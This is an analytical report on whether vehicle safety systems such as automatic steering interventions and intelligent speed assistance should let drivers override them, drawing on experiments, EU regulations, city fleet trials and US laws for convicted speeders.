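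In the third experiment, 42 drivers met the same kinds of danger once a week for four weeks. They had 77 collisions in 168 encounters without help, then 26 with the adaptive system after reading its manual. After practical training on the third and fourth days, the number fell to 8 and then to zero. No group repeated the drives without training, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the training and how much from meeting the same four dangers again. Few car buyers would spend several hours on either.

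### Why drivers accepted automatic braking more readily

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that the ratings of braking and steering differ because people accept a machine that takes over what they could not do or failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that forbids what they want to do. Braking for a driver who has not reacted serves a purpose the driver already has, while cancelling a lane change goes against a decision the driver has just made.

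Surprise is a competing explanation. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that drivers accepted interventions that the system started by itself as long as the system could not surprise them. Drivers can usually see why their car brakes by itself, but they can't see why their steering stops working when the reason is a car in the blind spot. In the early experiments, the forbidden action was also the one with the hidden reason, so the results don't separate the two explanations. Showing drivers the hidden car just before cancelling their steering would help to do so.

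The later ratings suggest that drivers don't reject a system merely because it prohibits an action. In the experiment with 48 drivers, they accepted cancelled steering more than the stiff wheel when the cancellation kept them from hitting a car they couldn't see, but they preferred the stiff wheel once they had met dangers that the system could not handle. They seem to have judged the prohibition partly by its results. However, Muslim and Itoh (2016), in *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, found that drivers were more willing to cooperate with a system when they were better able to regain control from it.

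If a system has an off switch, its safety benefit depends directly on whether drivers accept it enough to leave it on. In the worked example, cancelled steering prevents 9.5 collisions when everyone leaves it on. If drivers responsible for 30% of the lane changes switch it off, it prevents 6.65, the same as a stiff wheel that everyone leaves on. A designer who makes an intervention non-overridable to prevent those extra 2.85 collisions could therefore lose the whole benefit if enough drivers switch it off.

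### Questioning the assumptions

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the system's errors about the traffic and its errors about the driver are independent. This lets them treat as negligible the chance that the system falsely detects both an imminent lane change and danger in the lane. Two independent errors, each with a probability of 1%, coincide once in 10,000 cases. They would coincide once in 100 if they always occurred together, perhaps because of a fault in a shared computer.

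The system may also be more likely to make errors when the driver does. Heavy rain, for example, can hide a car from both the cameras and the driver. The system will then miss more of the dangers it was fitted to catch, which are those the driver misses. A single value of 95% for recognising danger, measured mostly in good weather, would therefore overstate how much the system helps.

In the 2007 and 2008 experiments, the system was assumed never to misread the traffic or the driver, as Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge. Without false interventions, an override has no legitimate use in the model and can only allow collisions that the system would have prevented. Drivers in such an experiment are also rating a system that never makes mistakes. Muslim and Itoh went further by adding dangers that the system missed. But the dangerous situations they describe always involved a real vehicle in or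 approaching the next lane, so these experiments do not show what drivers do when the wheel stiffens because the system has falsely detected a car.

The figure of 35 in the worked example assumes that drivers always push through a stiff wheel when the intervention is wrong. Suppose instead that 70% yield whether it is right or wrong. They then also give up about 70 of the 100 safe lane changes, so cancelled steering blocks only about 30 more than the stiff wheel does. A collision would have to be only 10.5 times as bad as a blocked change for cancelled steering to be the better choice. The figure stays at 10.5 whether 70% or 20% of drivers yield, because the extra changes that cancelled steering blocks and the extra collisions it prevents are both proportional to the share of drivers who don't yield.

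If drivers can tell dangerous lane changes from safe ones fairly well, so that 90% yield when the change is dangerous but only 30% when it is safe, the figure rises to about 74. An override is therefore worth having to the extent that drivers use it more when the system is wrong than when it is right. A count of prevented collisions reveals the average yield rate, which is weak evidence of that difference.

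The evidence on whether drivers can tell the difference is mixed, but they used their authority well when they had information that the system lacked. When a car was in the blind spot, drivers often could not tell the difference, and some steered into it despite the stiff wheel. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, likewise warn that an overridable intervention can be less effective when uncertain drivers reason incorrectly about the situation. But when the car ahead stopped, drivers could see it and the system could not, and those who could still steer had fewer than half as many collisions with it as those who could not.

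The system cannot easily detect which case it is in. Inagaki's 2018 article gives three possible explanations for a driver steering towards an approaching car. The driver may not have noticed the car, may have judged it far enough away, or may know it is close and be avoiding something worse ahead. The steering movement can look the same in all three. Inagaki therefore considers the overridable design safer for lane changes, although he accepts that some mistaken drivers will crash. He makes an exception for a driver in a car park who presses the accelerator instead of the brake, because he thinks the system can detect that this is unintentional.

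The example also assumes that the number of unsafe lane changes stays at ten, although drivers who trust the system might check their mirrors less. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators worried about this kind of overreliance, and that early automatic braking was therefore designed to reduce the damage from collisions rather than to avoid them. In lane changing, overreliance would do more harm with the overridable design. The stiff wheel lets through about a third of the unsafe changes, so its benefit would disappear if careless drivers made three times as many. Cancelled steering lets through one in twenty, so its benefit would disappear only if they made twenty times as many. That comparison leaves out the dangers that neither system can detect, against which a driver who has stopped looking has no protection.

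### Conditions that favour each choice

A non-overridable intervention makes most sense when the system can detect a danger that the driver cannot, such as a car in the blind spot. False interventions must be rare compared with real dangers. The designer has to measure both in ordinary traffic, because a simulator drive with many hazards makes the system look more useful than it would be on the road. A false intervention should only delay the driver. It also helps if the intervention is short and the driver can quickly see or hear the reason for it. When there is too little time for anyone to notice and correct an error, removing the override makes little difference, but false interventions must be even rarer.

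An overridable intervention is better when the driver is likely to know something the system doesn't, as with any steering system that monitors the next lane but not the road ahead. It is also better when drivers reasonably disagree about what is dangerous, such as the size of a gap, and when steering may be the only way to avoid a collision. The designer has to accept that some drivers will override it when they are wrong, and should check that its resistance is more effective than a cheaper warning.

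A designer need not make the same choice for every danger. The adaptive system in Muslim and Itoh's experiments took away the driver's authority only for vehicles in the blind spot, where the driver had least to contribute. It still could not detect a car stopping ahead, so it would have left a driver in the tanker's position without steering. With a forward sensor, the system could return steering to the driver whenever the lane ahead was blocked. If the designer cannot add one, the case for letting the driver override the system is strong even when the other vehicle is in the blind spot, unless tests show that such emergencies make up only a very small share of the lane changes the system blocks.

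## Designing a speed limiter that can or cannot be overridden

A driver has much more time to override speed control than emergency steering, so the override is easier to design. The law also specifies more of the details. The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new types of car, van, truck and bus since July 2022, and in all new vehicles since July 2024. The European Commission's technical rules for ISA are thorough enough to use as a design specification.

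Every ISA system must work out the local speed limit and show it to the driver. The result is called the "perceived speed limit" in the rules because it may be wrong. The manufacturer then adds either a warning or a speed control function.

### Three ways to warn and one to intervene

| Feedback | When it starts | When it must stop | Does it cut power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound after 5 seconds at most | No |
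| Flashing light, then a stiffer or vibrating accelerator | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal after 12 seconds at most | No |
| Stiffer accelerator alone | Within 1.5 seconds | After 20 seconds at most | No |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | No time limit | Yes |

The warning sound starts after a delay that depends on the car's speed and runs from the moment the speedometer passes the perceived limit. At 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the sound starts after four seconds and lasts at most five. The driver can then continue at 60 km/h without hearing it again, unless something such as a lower limit triggers a new warning.

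The European Road Safety Charter, the European Union's road-safety platform, classifies only sound and vibration as pure warnings in *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. It excludes pedal stiffening because a stiffer pedal gently pushes the driver's foot back and helps to slow the car. But the stiffer pedal is still only a warning, because a driver who holds it in place loses no speed.

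### How speed control works and how it yields

The speed control function has to hold the car at the perceived limit or no more than 5 km/h below it, and the Commission wants manufacturers to stay as close to the limit as possible to avoid annoying drivers. The car may not decelerate at more than 3.0 m/s², about a third of the rate possible in an emergency stop on a dry road. Cars and vans may use their ordinary brakes to slow down, but trucks and buses may use only an endurance brake, which slows a heavy vehicle without wearing out the wheel brakes, and only after the system has cut power to a minimum.

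The driver must be able to override the intervention by a "positive action", such as pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. Kick-down must not be the only way to do this. This rule is sensible because kick-down also demands full power, so a driver who wanted to go 5 km/h faster would have to request the car's strongest acceleration.

The override clause doesn't give a figure for how much harder or deeper the driver has to press. If the threshold is too low, drivers will override by accident, because pressing a little more is a natural reaction when a car stops gaining speed. UNECE's *Draft Supplement 1 to Regulation No. 89* (2002) contains a test that could help. It covers limiters that drivers set themselves and can exceed by a positive action, such as kick-down.

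The tester switches the limiter off and measures the pedal force needed to exceed the set speed by 20 km/h or 20%, whichever is greater. For a limiter set to 50 km/h, this is the force needed to reach 70 km/h. The tester then switches the limiter on and applies the same force. The car passes only if it settles at no more than 53 km/h. An ISA designer could use this test to check that an ordinary extra push does not override the system, and set the override force slightly above the test force. An earlier proposal, which UNECE circulated in 1999, was stricter. It let drivers exceed their set speed only if the pedal pushed back at least twice as hard and a quiet sound kept repeating.

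After an override, speed control stays suspended until one of these events:

- The car's speed falls to the perceived limit or below it.
- The driver takes the foot completely off the accelerator for more than six seconds.
- The driver uses an endurance brake.
- The perceived limit changes to a lower value.

The driver has to push the accelerator hard only once. After that, ordinary pressure is enough to stay above the limit, possibly for the whole length of a village. When the limiter resumes control because the driver lifts their foot or an endurance brake engages, the car may still be speeding. It must then keep slowing at about the same rate as just before, so that the driver does not feel a jolt.

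### One drive under speed control

Suppose a driver passes a 50 km/h sign at 60 km/h and holds the accelerator steady. The system has up to two seconds after the sign to recognise the limit and another 1.5 seconds to intervene. The car can therefore travel nearly 60 metres into the zone before it starts to slow. Further on, the driver catches up with a tractor travelling at 30 km/h.

| Moment | Speed in km/h | Who sets the speed |
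|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.5 seconds after the sign | 60 | The driver |
| The system cuts power | 60, falling to 50 | The system, unless the driver brakes or overrides |
| The road ahead is clear | Up to 50 | The system sets the maximum and the driver may go slower |
| Behind the tractor | 30 | The driver |
| Pulling out to overtake | 30, rising to 50 | The driver |
| Pressing harder to get past | 50, rising to 65 | The driver, who has overridden the system |
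| Easing off after the tractor | 65, falling to 50 | The driver |
| Back at the limit | Up to 50 | The system sets the maximum again |

If the car has to gain 40 metres on the tractor, overtaking at a steady 50 km/h takes about seven seconds and 100 metres of road. At 65 km/h it takes about four seconds and 74 metres, so the driver spends less time in the oncoming lane but is breaking the speed limit. Under the European Commission's rules, the driver is always responsible for obeying traffic law, and ISA is only a "best-effort driver assistance system".

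If the driver instead settles at 58 after passing the tractor, none of the four events has happened, so the system stays suspended and the driver continues to set the speed. A sign for a 30 zone would reactivate the system.

### Switching off and choosing a stricter setting

The driver must also be able to switch off ISA, either completely or only its warning or speed control, with the speed limit still displayed. ISA comes back on each time someone starts the vehicle, although the manufacturer may limit this to starts after the driver's door has been opened. A delivery driver who restarts the engine without getting out could therefore find ISA still off. While ISA is completely off, a light must stay on to inform the driver. Switching it back on must not take more steps than switching it off.

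The clause sets no minimum number of steps for switching off intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The European Transport Safety Council wanted to require a sequence of actions, partly to distinguish more clearly between deactivating the system and overriding it. If one press of a button turns ISA off for the journey, that may be less effort than pushing through the pedal's resistance every time, and a driver who only wanted to pass one tractor loses the system until the next start.

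The manufacturer may offer a stricter override, such as kick-down, where the driver must floor the pedal, but may not impose it, because the design is acceptable only with the driver's consent. Someone who tends to speed when late can choose this setting the evening before to make speeding harder. They may regret the choice in the morning, but can still floor the pedal if they suddenly need to.

The driver can consent to making the override harder but cannot give it up, because the stricter setting must still let some positive action override the limiter. One person's consent also does not extend to another. If a parent chooses the kick-down setting before lending the car to a son or daughter, the borrower has at most accepted it as a condition of the loan. The clause refers only to "the driver" and does not address shared cars. A designer could link the setting to each driver's profile or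 show it when the car starts. Otherwise, the second driver might discover halfway through overtaking that the usual push on the accelerator does not override the limiter.

Some carmakers let owners set a speed limit for other drivers. *Anioł stróż z przyciskiem „off”. Dlaczego kierowcy wyłączają asystenta prędkości?* (2026) ("Guardian angel with an 'off' button: why do drivers switch off the speed assistant?"), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes two such systems. Ford's MyKey, on sale since 2009, let the owner assign a limit of 130 km/h to a particular key. Volvo's Care Key lets an owner set a limit before lending the car to a relative or a less experienced driver.

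### Fixed limits on trucks and cars

The limiter on a heavy truck works mainly by restricting the fuel supply to the engine. Under the older directive from the Council of the European Communities, it may not apply the ordinary brakes, and it may use an endurance brake only once it has cut the fuel to a minimum. A loaded truck can therefore roll past its set speed on a long descent, and the driver has to slow it. Even if it is faulty or has been tampered with, the limiter also may not make the engine produce more power than the driver requests with the pedal.

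With a speed limiter that can't be overridden, the driver can still steer, brake and change gear, but can't exceed the set speed to finish a slow overtaking manoeuvre. If a truck limited to 90 km/h passes another doing 88 and has to gain 60 metres, it needs nearly two minutes and 2.7 kilometres. If the other driver speeds up slightly, the overtaking driver can only drop back. A plate in the cab shows the set speed, so the driver can at least work this out before starting to overtake.

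UNECE's 2002 text allows a truck to have a second speed limiter that the driver sets. If the fixed limiter is set to 90 km/h and the driver sets the second to 70 km/h, the driver can exceed 70 by pressing the accelerator all the way down (kick-down), but cannot exceed 90.

Carmakers also cap top speed. According to Rzeczpospolita, BMW limited its 750i to 250 km/h in 1987, and Mercedes and Audi later adopted the same figure. Volvo introduced a limit of 180 km/h in 2020, admitting that it was controversial and that the company might lose customers. Renault announced in 2021 that its Renault and Dacia models would have the same limit as Volvo's. In everyday driving in Europe, drivers would notice such a cap mainly on German motorways without a speed limit.

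Like a truck limiter, a fixed speed cap on a car needs only the vehicle's own speed, so a badly placed road sign could not affect it, though a faulty speed signal could. But a car capped at 180 km/h can still pass a school at that speed. A cap is more useful on trucks because their legal limits on fast roads are closer to the cap.

The European Commission relies on the fixed limiter where intelligent speed assistance (ISA) cannot determine the limit for a heavy vehicle with certainty. On a truck limited to 90 km/h, ISA stops controlling the speed from 81 km/h upwards, unless a numerical sign for that kind of vehicle gives the limit or the limit drops, for example at the end of a motorway. When ISA is not controlling the speed, the driver sets it between 81 and 90 km/h.

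### What happens when the system misreads a sign

Suppose a car is doing 130 km/h on a motorway when its camera detects a 60 km/h sign on an exit road. Speed control cuts the power, and the driver takes two seconds to notice and press the accelerator harder. In that time, the car loses about 7 km/h if it slows at 1 m/s², or about 22 km/h at the maximum of 3 m/s². The slowdown is unpleasant with a truck close behind, but the driver can override it.

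With a non-overridable system, the car would keep slowing to 60 km/h, which would take about 19 seconds at the lower rate and under seven at the higher one. Other cars would then approach from behind at a relative speed of 70 km/h. The car would stay at 60 until the system found a better reading. An off switch would help only if the driver could find it in time.

Even with the overridable system, the driver may have to press the accelerator more than once. If the driver releases it for more than six seconds because traffic is slowing from 120 to 100, speed control restarts with a target of 60 again, because the system still has the wrong limit.

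If the system mistakes a 50 sign for an 80, overridable and non-overridable limiters behave alike. Neither intervenes at 60, and the driver can slow down with either. An override therefore helps with a misread sign only when the system reads the limit as lower than it is.

The Commission requires 90% accuracy by distance only where signs are undamaged, uncovered and not hidden by the weather. Where the national limit depends on conditions such as the weather, the time of day or whether the car has a trailer, the system may assume the most common case. Such a system can be acceptable if the driver can correct it with one push, but it is far too unreliable if the driver cannot. ETSC wanted at least 95% accuracy by distance even for the overridable system.

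### Sound warnings or the accelerator

ETSC also wanted the Commission to remove the sound and the vibrating pedal from the permitted options, leaving manufacturers to choose between a stiffer pedal and speed control, each with a visual warning. ETSC argued that drivers find sounds so annoying that they switch the system off, and cited a survey by ACEA, the carmakers' own association, that put the likelihood of this at 90%. Its other main evidence was a simulator study it had commissioned from Oliver Carsten and colleagues at the University of Leeds. Thirty people drove the same 14-kilometre route with each kind of feedback and rated it on a scale that ETSC shows running from −2 to 2.

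| Feedback | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.61 | −0.78 |
| Vibrating pedal | 0.59 | −0.80 |
| Stiffer pedal | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Speed control with vibrating pedal | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Speed control alone | 0.85 | 0.23 |

These ratings are stronger evidence for speed control than for the stiffer pedal, which drivers found useful but did not enjoy. They don't settle the case against the warning sound that the Commission allowed, because that sound starts after a few seconds and soon stops, while the participants heard an ordinary warning. Carsten thought the delayed sound would probably still be annoying, and less effective because it doesn't respond immediately.

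ETSC estimated that a stiffer pedal or speed control could reduce fatal collisions by 20 to 25%, compared with 5 to 10% for visual warnings alone. It placed audible warnings closer to visual ones because both only advise the driver. This comparison is weak because a driver can overlook a light much more easily than a sound.

ETSC attributed the sound option to "strong and sustained industry pressure". In its explanatory memorandum, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Cover Note* (2021), the Commission argued that manufacturers need a choice because not every kind of feedback suits every engine, hybrid system or gearbox. It accepted that sound was annoying but considered it very effective at making drivers react. The light comes first so that drivers can slow down before the sound starts, and the sound is short so that they will tolerate it.

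Cost was probably another reason to choose sound over a stiffer pedal, since a car already has a speaker but needs extra hardware to stiffen the pedal. Cost is a weaker reason to choose sound over speed control, because a car with an electronic accelerator can already reduce power through software.

The memorandum describes all four options as "equally safe and effective", but also states that there is no conclusive evidence about which works best or annoys drivers least in real traffic. The Commission planned to assess them by the end of 2025, using data from manufacturers. Manufacturers must report how much drivers use ISA, broken down by type of feedback. They must also report how often drivers keep to the perceived limit or override it, but they don't have to break down these figures by type. The Commission could therefore learn which type drivers switch off most, but not which type best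 keeps them to the limit.

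## What drivers do with overridable and fixed speed limiters

European researchers put speed limiters in ordinary drivers' cars long before the EU required intelligent speed assistance (ISA). In a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, drivers could not override the limiter. The French LAVIA trial compared advisory, voluntary and mandatory versions, and the University of Leeds led several trials in Britain.

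Other early work forecast how many lives ISA could save. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, cite a Dutch estimate that ISA could reduce deaths by 21% and hospital admissions by 15%. An EU project called PROSPER forecast 19 to 28% fewer deaths, depending on the country, if ISA spread through the market, and 26 to 50% fewer if governments required it. Although these figures are calculations rather than crash counts, the difference between the two PROSPER scenarios suggests that ISA would save more lives if drivers could not choose to go without it.

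More recently, cities and haulage firms have fitted limiters to work vehicles. The drivers usually can't switch the limiter off, though some can override it.

### New York City's fleet

New York City began fitting limiters to municipal vehicles in 2022. The device takes the speed limit from a GPS map and stops the vehicle from accelerating once it is 11 mph (18 km/h) over that limit, but never brakes. Drivers cannot switch it off, but they can press a dashboard button to override it for 15 seconds, for example when merging onto a highway or when the device has the wrong limit.

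Yahoodik and colleagues, most of them at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, compared 270 vehicles that had the limiter with 270 similar vehicles that did not. They looked at the 60 days before and after each limiter was activated, and counted only the time a vehicle spent within 5 mph of the speed limit or above it. This excluded traffic jams, where drivers could not have sped.

| Vehicles | Time spent more than 11 mph over the limit, before | After | Change |
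|---|---|---|---|
| With a limiter | 3.17% | 1.14% | 64% less |
| Without a limiter | 3.13% | 3.43% | 10% more |

The comparison group makes this fairly strong evidence that the limiter caused the change. Some speeding remained because a vehicle can roll downhill above the threshold, or enter a slower zone at the speed allowed in the previous one. Drivers could also override the limiter by pressing the button, but the results don't show how much of the remaining 1.14% came from this.

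Drivers spent as much time as before at speeds up to 11 mph over the limit, where the limiter did not intervene, so it did not make them more cautious in general. On a 25 mph street, they could still drive at 36 mph. Speeding by more than 11 mph fell by 82% on roads with a 50 mph limit but by only 50% on 25 mph streets, where it was already rare.

The fixed margin lets a driver exceed a 20 mph limit by 55% but a 50 mph limit by only 22%, so it is proportionally largest where pedestrians are most at risk. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest trying a 20% margin everywhere, which would hold vehicles to 24 mph in a 20 mph zone and 60 mph in a 50 mph zone.

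The study also covered 130 vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. In the month after the limiters went live, these vehicles spent 49% less of their time driving more than 11 mph over the speed limit. They also spent slightly more time just below that threshold, so some drivers seem to have driven as fast as the limiter allowed.

Among these habitual speeders, 59 of the 61 vehicles with the worst driving beforehand improved, compared with 41 of the 61 with the best. That contrast probably exaggerates how well limiters work on the worst drivers. A vehicle that had a bad month by chance would tend to look better the next month even without a limiter, and this group had no matched vehicles for comparison. The records also track vehicles rather than drivers, and several employees may share a city car. Yahoodik and colleagues call the results preliminary.

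### How often drivers pressed the button

Drivers of the first 50 cars disabled the cap hundreds of times in four months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). Even 1,000 overrides would have averaged only five per car per month.

The city's Department of Citywide Administrative Services, which runs the fleet, said that drivers seemed to use the button most in the early weeks, while they were testing the new technology. Three years later, Keith Kerman, the city's chief fleet officer, said in Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026) that drivers rarely used the button after trying it out at the beginning, though he gave no figures.

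A low override rate among these drivers doesn't mean that private motorists would also override rarely. City employees know that their employer monitors their speed, and the 11 mph margin removes most everyday reasons to override. For example, a driver can do 33 mph in a 25 mph zone without pressing the button. If the city reduced the margin to zero, drivers might override far more often.

The total also counts justified and unjustified overrides together. New York has roads stacked above each other and fast roads beside slow service roads, so the device sometimes applied the wrong limit. Fleet managers corrected the map by hand in these places so that drivers would not need the button. To separate the two kinds of override, the city would have to match each press to the vehicle's position and the true speed limit there.

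City of New York's *Executive Order No. 19* (2026), signed in July, requires ISA on newly bought or leased civilian vehicles, with exemptions such as emergency vehicles and snow ploughs. It defines ISA as a system that the driver can temporarily override in an emergency or when "certain traffic navigation needs" justify it. The order also requires the fleet department to measure speeding, collisions and the use of overrides. The city had already equipped 1,000 vehicles with ISA when the order was signed.

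This override lasts only 15 seconds, while the European one can last for the length of a village. At 60 mph, a car covers about 400 metres in that time. This is enough to join a highway, but a driver who wanted to speed all the way to work would have to keep pressing the button.

### London buses and commercial fleets

London has required ISA on all new buses since 2019, and about 4,500 buses, half the fleet, had it by August 2024. Yahoodik and colleagues report results from a Transport for London evaluation of two routes. The share of time in 20 mph zones that buses spent speeding fell with ISA from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other.

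Transport for London fitted ISA to 360 of its other vehicles. Their speeding events per 1,000 miles fell by 60% in 20 mph zones and by 89% in 60 mph zones. As in New York, the improvement was greater on faster roads. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because these London figures include any speed above the limit, while New York's include only speeds more than 11 mph above it.

Commercial fleets offer a more direct view of the choice between overridable and non-overridable limiters, because different companies have chosen differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published a study of them in March 2026. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, contacted 13 fleets, of which eight had used or piloted active ISA, the kind that physically limits speed. Seven of the eight described how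 they had set it up:

| | Held to the speed limit | Allowed somewhat above it |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 2 fleets | 2 fleets |
| Brief override | 2 fleets | 1 fleet |

The fleets that allowed an override generally limited it to a short period, such as 10 or 30 seconds. They also limited how often drivers could use it, for example by allowing two overrides per trip or requiring a two-minute wait after each one. Where fleets allowed some speeding, the margin was 2 to 5 mph, much less than New York's. Two fleets set the limiter at exactly the speed limit because they feared that a margin could suggest, in a lawsuit after a crash, that the company tolerated speeding.

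All eight fleets reported less speeding. One manager said that camera tickets had fallen from between six and eight a week to one in nine weeks, and another estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by about 30%. The fleets supplied these figures themselves, without comparison groups, and some had other safety technology. Because the fleets chose to take part, those that had bad experiences with ISA may be missing. Fleets with and without an override all reported improvements, so the study cannot show which arrangement works better. Yahoodik and colleagues say that how these settings affect safety and drivers' acceptance is unclear.

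Managers at all but one fleet said that drivers disliked ISA at first, and managers at two fleets said that a very small number had left because of it. Some drivers complained that they could meet their schedules only by speeding. An override does not solve this problem, because a driver who is late on every route would need it constantly, so the company has to change the schedule.

Other drivers feared merging into faster traffic, or provoking aggressive drivers by holding them up. Acceptance generally grew with experience, although some managers described this acceptance as resignation. Two managers thought newly trained drivers accepted ISA more easily because they had never driven a truck without it.

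One fleet reported that the limiter had stopped a vehicle from accelerating while its driver was having a seizure. Drivers can override most European limiters by pressing the accelerator hard. Such a limiter might not have helped, because a driver could press the pedal unintentionally during a seizure. A separate override button avoids this problem, but it takes longer to find in an emergency because the driver has to look for it or remember where it is.

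### Misread limits and switching off

Seven of the fleets had trouble with wrong speed limits. The device might apply a side street's limit to a truck on a highway ramp, or miss a new work zone. Most fleets said they corrected such errors within 24 hours, some in as little as 15 minutes, because drivers could report them to a manager or the supplier. In one fleet, some drivers began refusing to drive vehicles with ISA after incorrect limits affected them.

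Private motorists rarely have anyone to correct the map for them. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested how often their cars would display the wrong limit. According to Auto Express, Thatcham's team drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. Thatcham calculated the share of the distance over which each car displayed the right limit, the measure used for European approval, and checked whether the display was right each time the limit changed.

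The two measures gave different results. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports that the worst car had the correct limit for 91% of the distance but at only 74% of the changes. The best car, which Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies as the BMW, scored 98% and 90%. On a journey with 20 limit changes, the best car would get about two wrong and the worst about five. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph.

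A car can display the correct speed limit for most of a route even if it updates late at every change. If a 20-kilometre route has ten changes of limit and the car displays the old limit for 200 metres after each one, the display is wrong for two kilometres, so the car scores 90% by distance. Long stretches of motorway raise this score further, because a single correct reading counts for many kilometres.

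Errors where the speed limit changes matter most for a system that controls speed, because that is where it must start or stop holding the car back. A car that misses a change from 60 to 30 mph fails to slow down, and one that misses the change back to 60 holds up its driver and everyone behind. A brief override would be enough if the car read the next sign correctly, but not if it stayed wrong for several kilometres. Thatcham measured the limits that the cars displayed, not how often they wrongly intervened. In a car that only warns the driver, a wrong display might cause just an unnecessary sound.

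Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* reports that Thatcham worries repeated errors lead drivers to switch ISA off. This is plausible, and the truck drivers who refused vehicles with ISA are an example, but the test did not track what drivers did after an error. A survey of more than 1,500 drivers by the British consumer organisation Which? found that 54% switched off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. Their reasons included finding the technology dangerous, distracting or useless. The figure also covers features such as lane keeping and automatic braking, so it overstates how many drivers switch off ISA.

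Surveys are a weak substitute for records from the vehicles because they rely on drivers' memories. The data that manufacturers must report under the EU rules avoid this problem, but a low override rate would be encouraging only if ISA is usually on, because a driver who switches it off at the start of every journey never overrides it.

Yahoodik and colleagues describe an American survey of 1,802 drivers in which about half found a limiter that prevents speeding acceptable, and nearly two thirds accepted a system that only warns. Drivers who said they often sped were less likely to accept either. If ISA is optional, many of the drivers who would slow down most are therefore likely to go without it. Habitual speeders in New York cut their worst speeding by half with a system they could not refuse.

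### Limiters for convicted speeders

Several American states have drawn the same conclusion about private drivers and now let courts or licensing authorities put a limiter in a dangerous driver's car. The District of Columbia passed such a law in 2024, and Virginia and Washington state followed in 2025. Families for Safe Streets, a campaign group, counts six more states that passed laws or budget provisions in 2026. Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*, an article for truckers, describes several of the programmes. Land Line's earlier *Super speeders could soon lose control to new safety tech* (2026) covers Washington state's programme.

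| State | Start | Drivers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | July 2026 | Those convicted of severe speeding, reckless driving or street racing |
| Maryland | October 2026 | Those convicted of repeat speeding, reckless driving or other serious offences |
| Hawaii | January 2028 | Those convicted of racing offences, while excessive speeders may get a warning-only system |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Those who lose their licence after two serious speeding offences in 12 months |
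| Washington | January 2029 | Those convicted of excessive speeding or reckless driving |

Accounts of Virginia's law differ on whether judges must order a speed limiter. When the state passed the law, Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers' Cars* (2025) reported that courts would have to order one for anyone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph. Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, writes that judges "may" order one. Orders typically last six months.

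New York's law relies on camera tickets instead of convictions. Drivers in New York City who get 16 speed-camera tickets within 12 months must install a limiter. Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"* reports that the limiter must stay in the car for at least a year, or two years after a second offence within ten years. Streetsblog NYC puts the number of affected drivers at about 15,000. One of them, a police officer, had 547 speed-camera and red-light violations since 2022.

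Lawmakers disagree about how much of an override these drivers should have. Washington lets them override the limiter three times a month. In a Virginia demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver floored the accelerator, but an alarm sounded and the car stayed at the limit, 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. Trying to bypass the device there can bring up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025). When New York's lawmakers agreed on their programme, Kerman said New York would still have to consider whether dangerous drivers should get the temporary release that city employees have.

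An override is harder to justify for these drivers because they have already misused their freedom to speed. With an unlimited 15-second override, a determined driver could press the button again and again. Washington's limit of three overrides prevents this, but a driver who uses them all in the first week out of impatience has none left for an emergency. The authorities could instead allow unlimited overrides and have the device report each one, so that the driver would have to explain a pattern of overrides afterwards. Somebody would then have to read the reports and act on them.

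The usual alternative to a limiter is a suspended licence. According to Land Line, drivers in Arizona's programme can refuse the device but then lose their licence, and those convicted of reckless driving or racing do not qualify. Even a limiter without an override restricts a driver less than a suspension does. Mari Leavitt, the legislator who sponsored Washington's law, doubts that suspensions work. Fortune reports that she cited studies in which around three quarters of people who lost their licences drove anyway.

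A limiter has a similar weakness, because it stays with one car. A driver who would ignore a suspension may also borrow someone else's vehicle. But the limiter does control the driver's usual car without a police officer having to stop it. The first statewide programme began only in July 2026, so it is too early to know how many people these laws will slow down.

### Speeding up to escape danger

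Drivers who object to non-overridable limiters often argue that they may have to accelerate to get out of danger. Truck drivers in the fleet study feared merging too slowly, and New York provides its button partly so that drivers can speed up in such situations. In Canada, truck driver Gene Michaud made the same argument in court.

Ontario requires large trucks to have a working speed limiter set to no more than 105 km/h. In 2009 an officer ticketed Michaud because his limiter was set to 109.4 km/h. He argued that the law put his life in danger and so violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to Today's Trucking's *Court Upholds Ontario Truck Speed Limiter Law*, he said he could not accelerate where ramps bring together vehicles at different speeds, pass slower vehicles quickly, or speed up to pull out of a jack-knife, in which the trailer swings round towards the cab.

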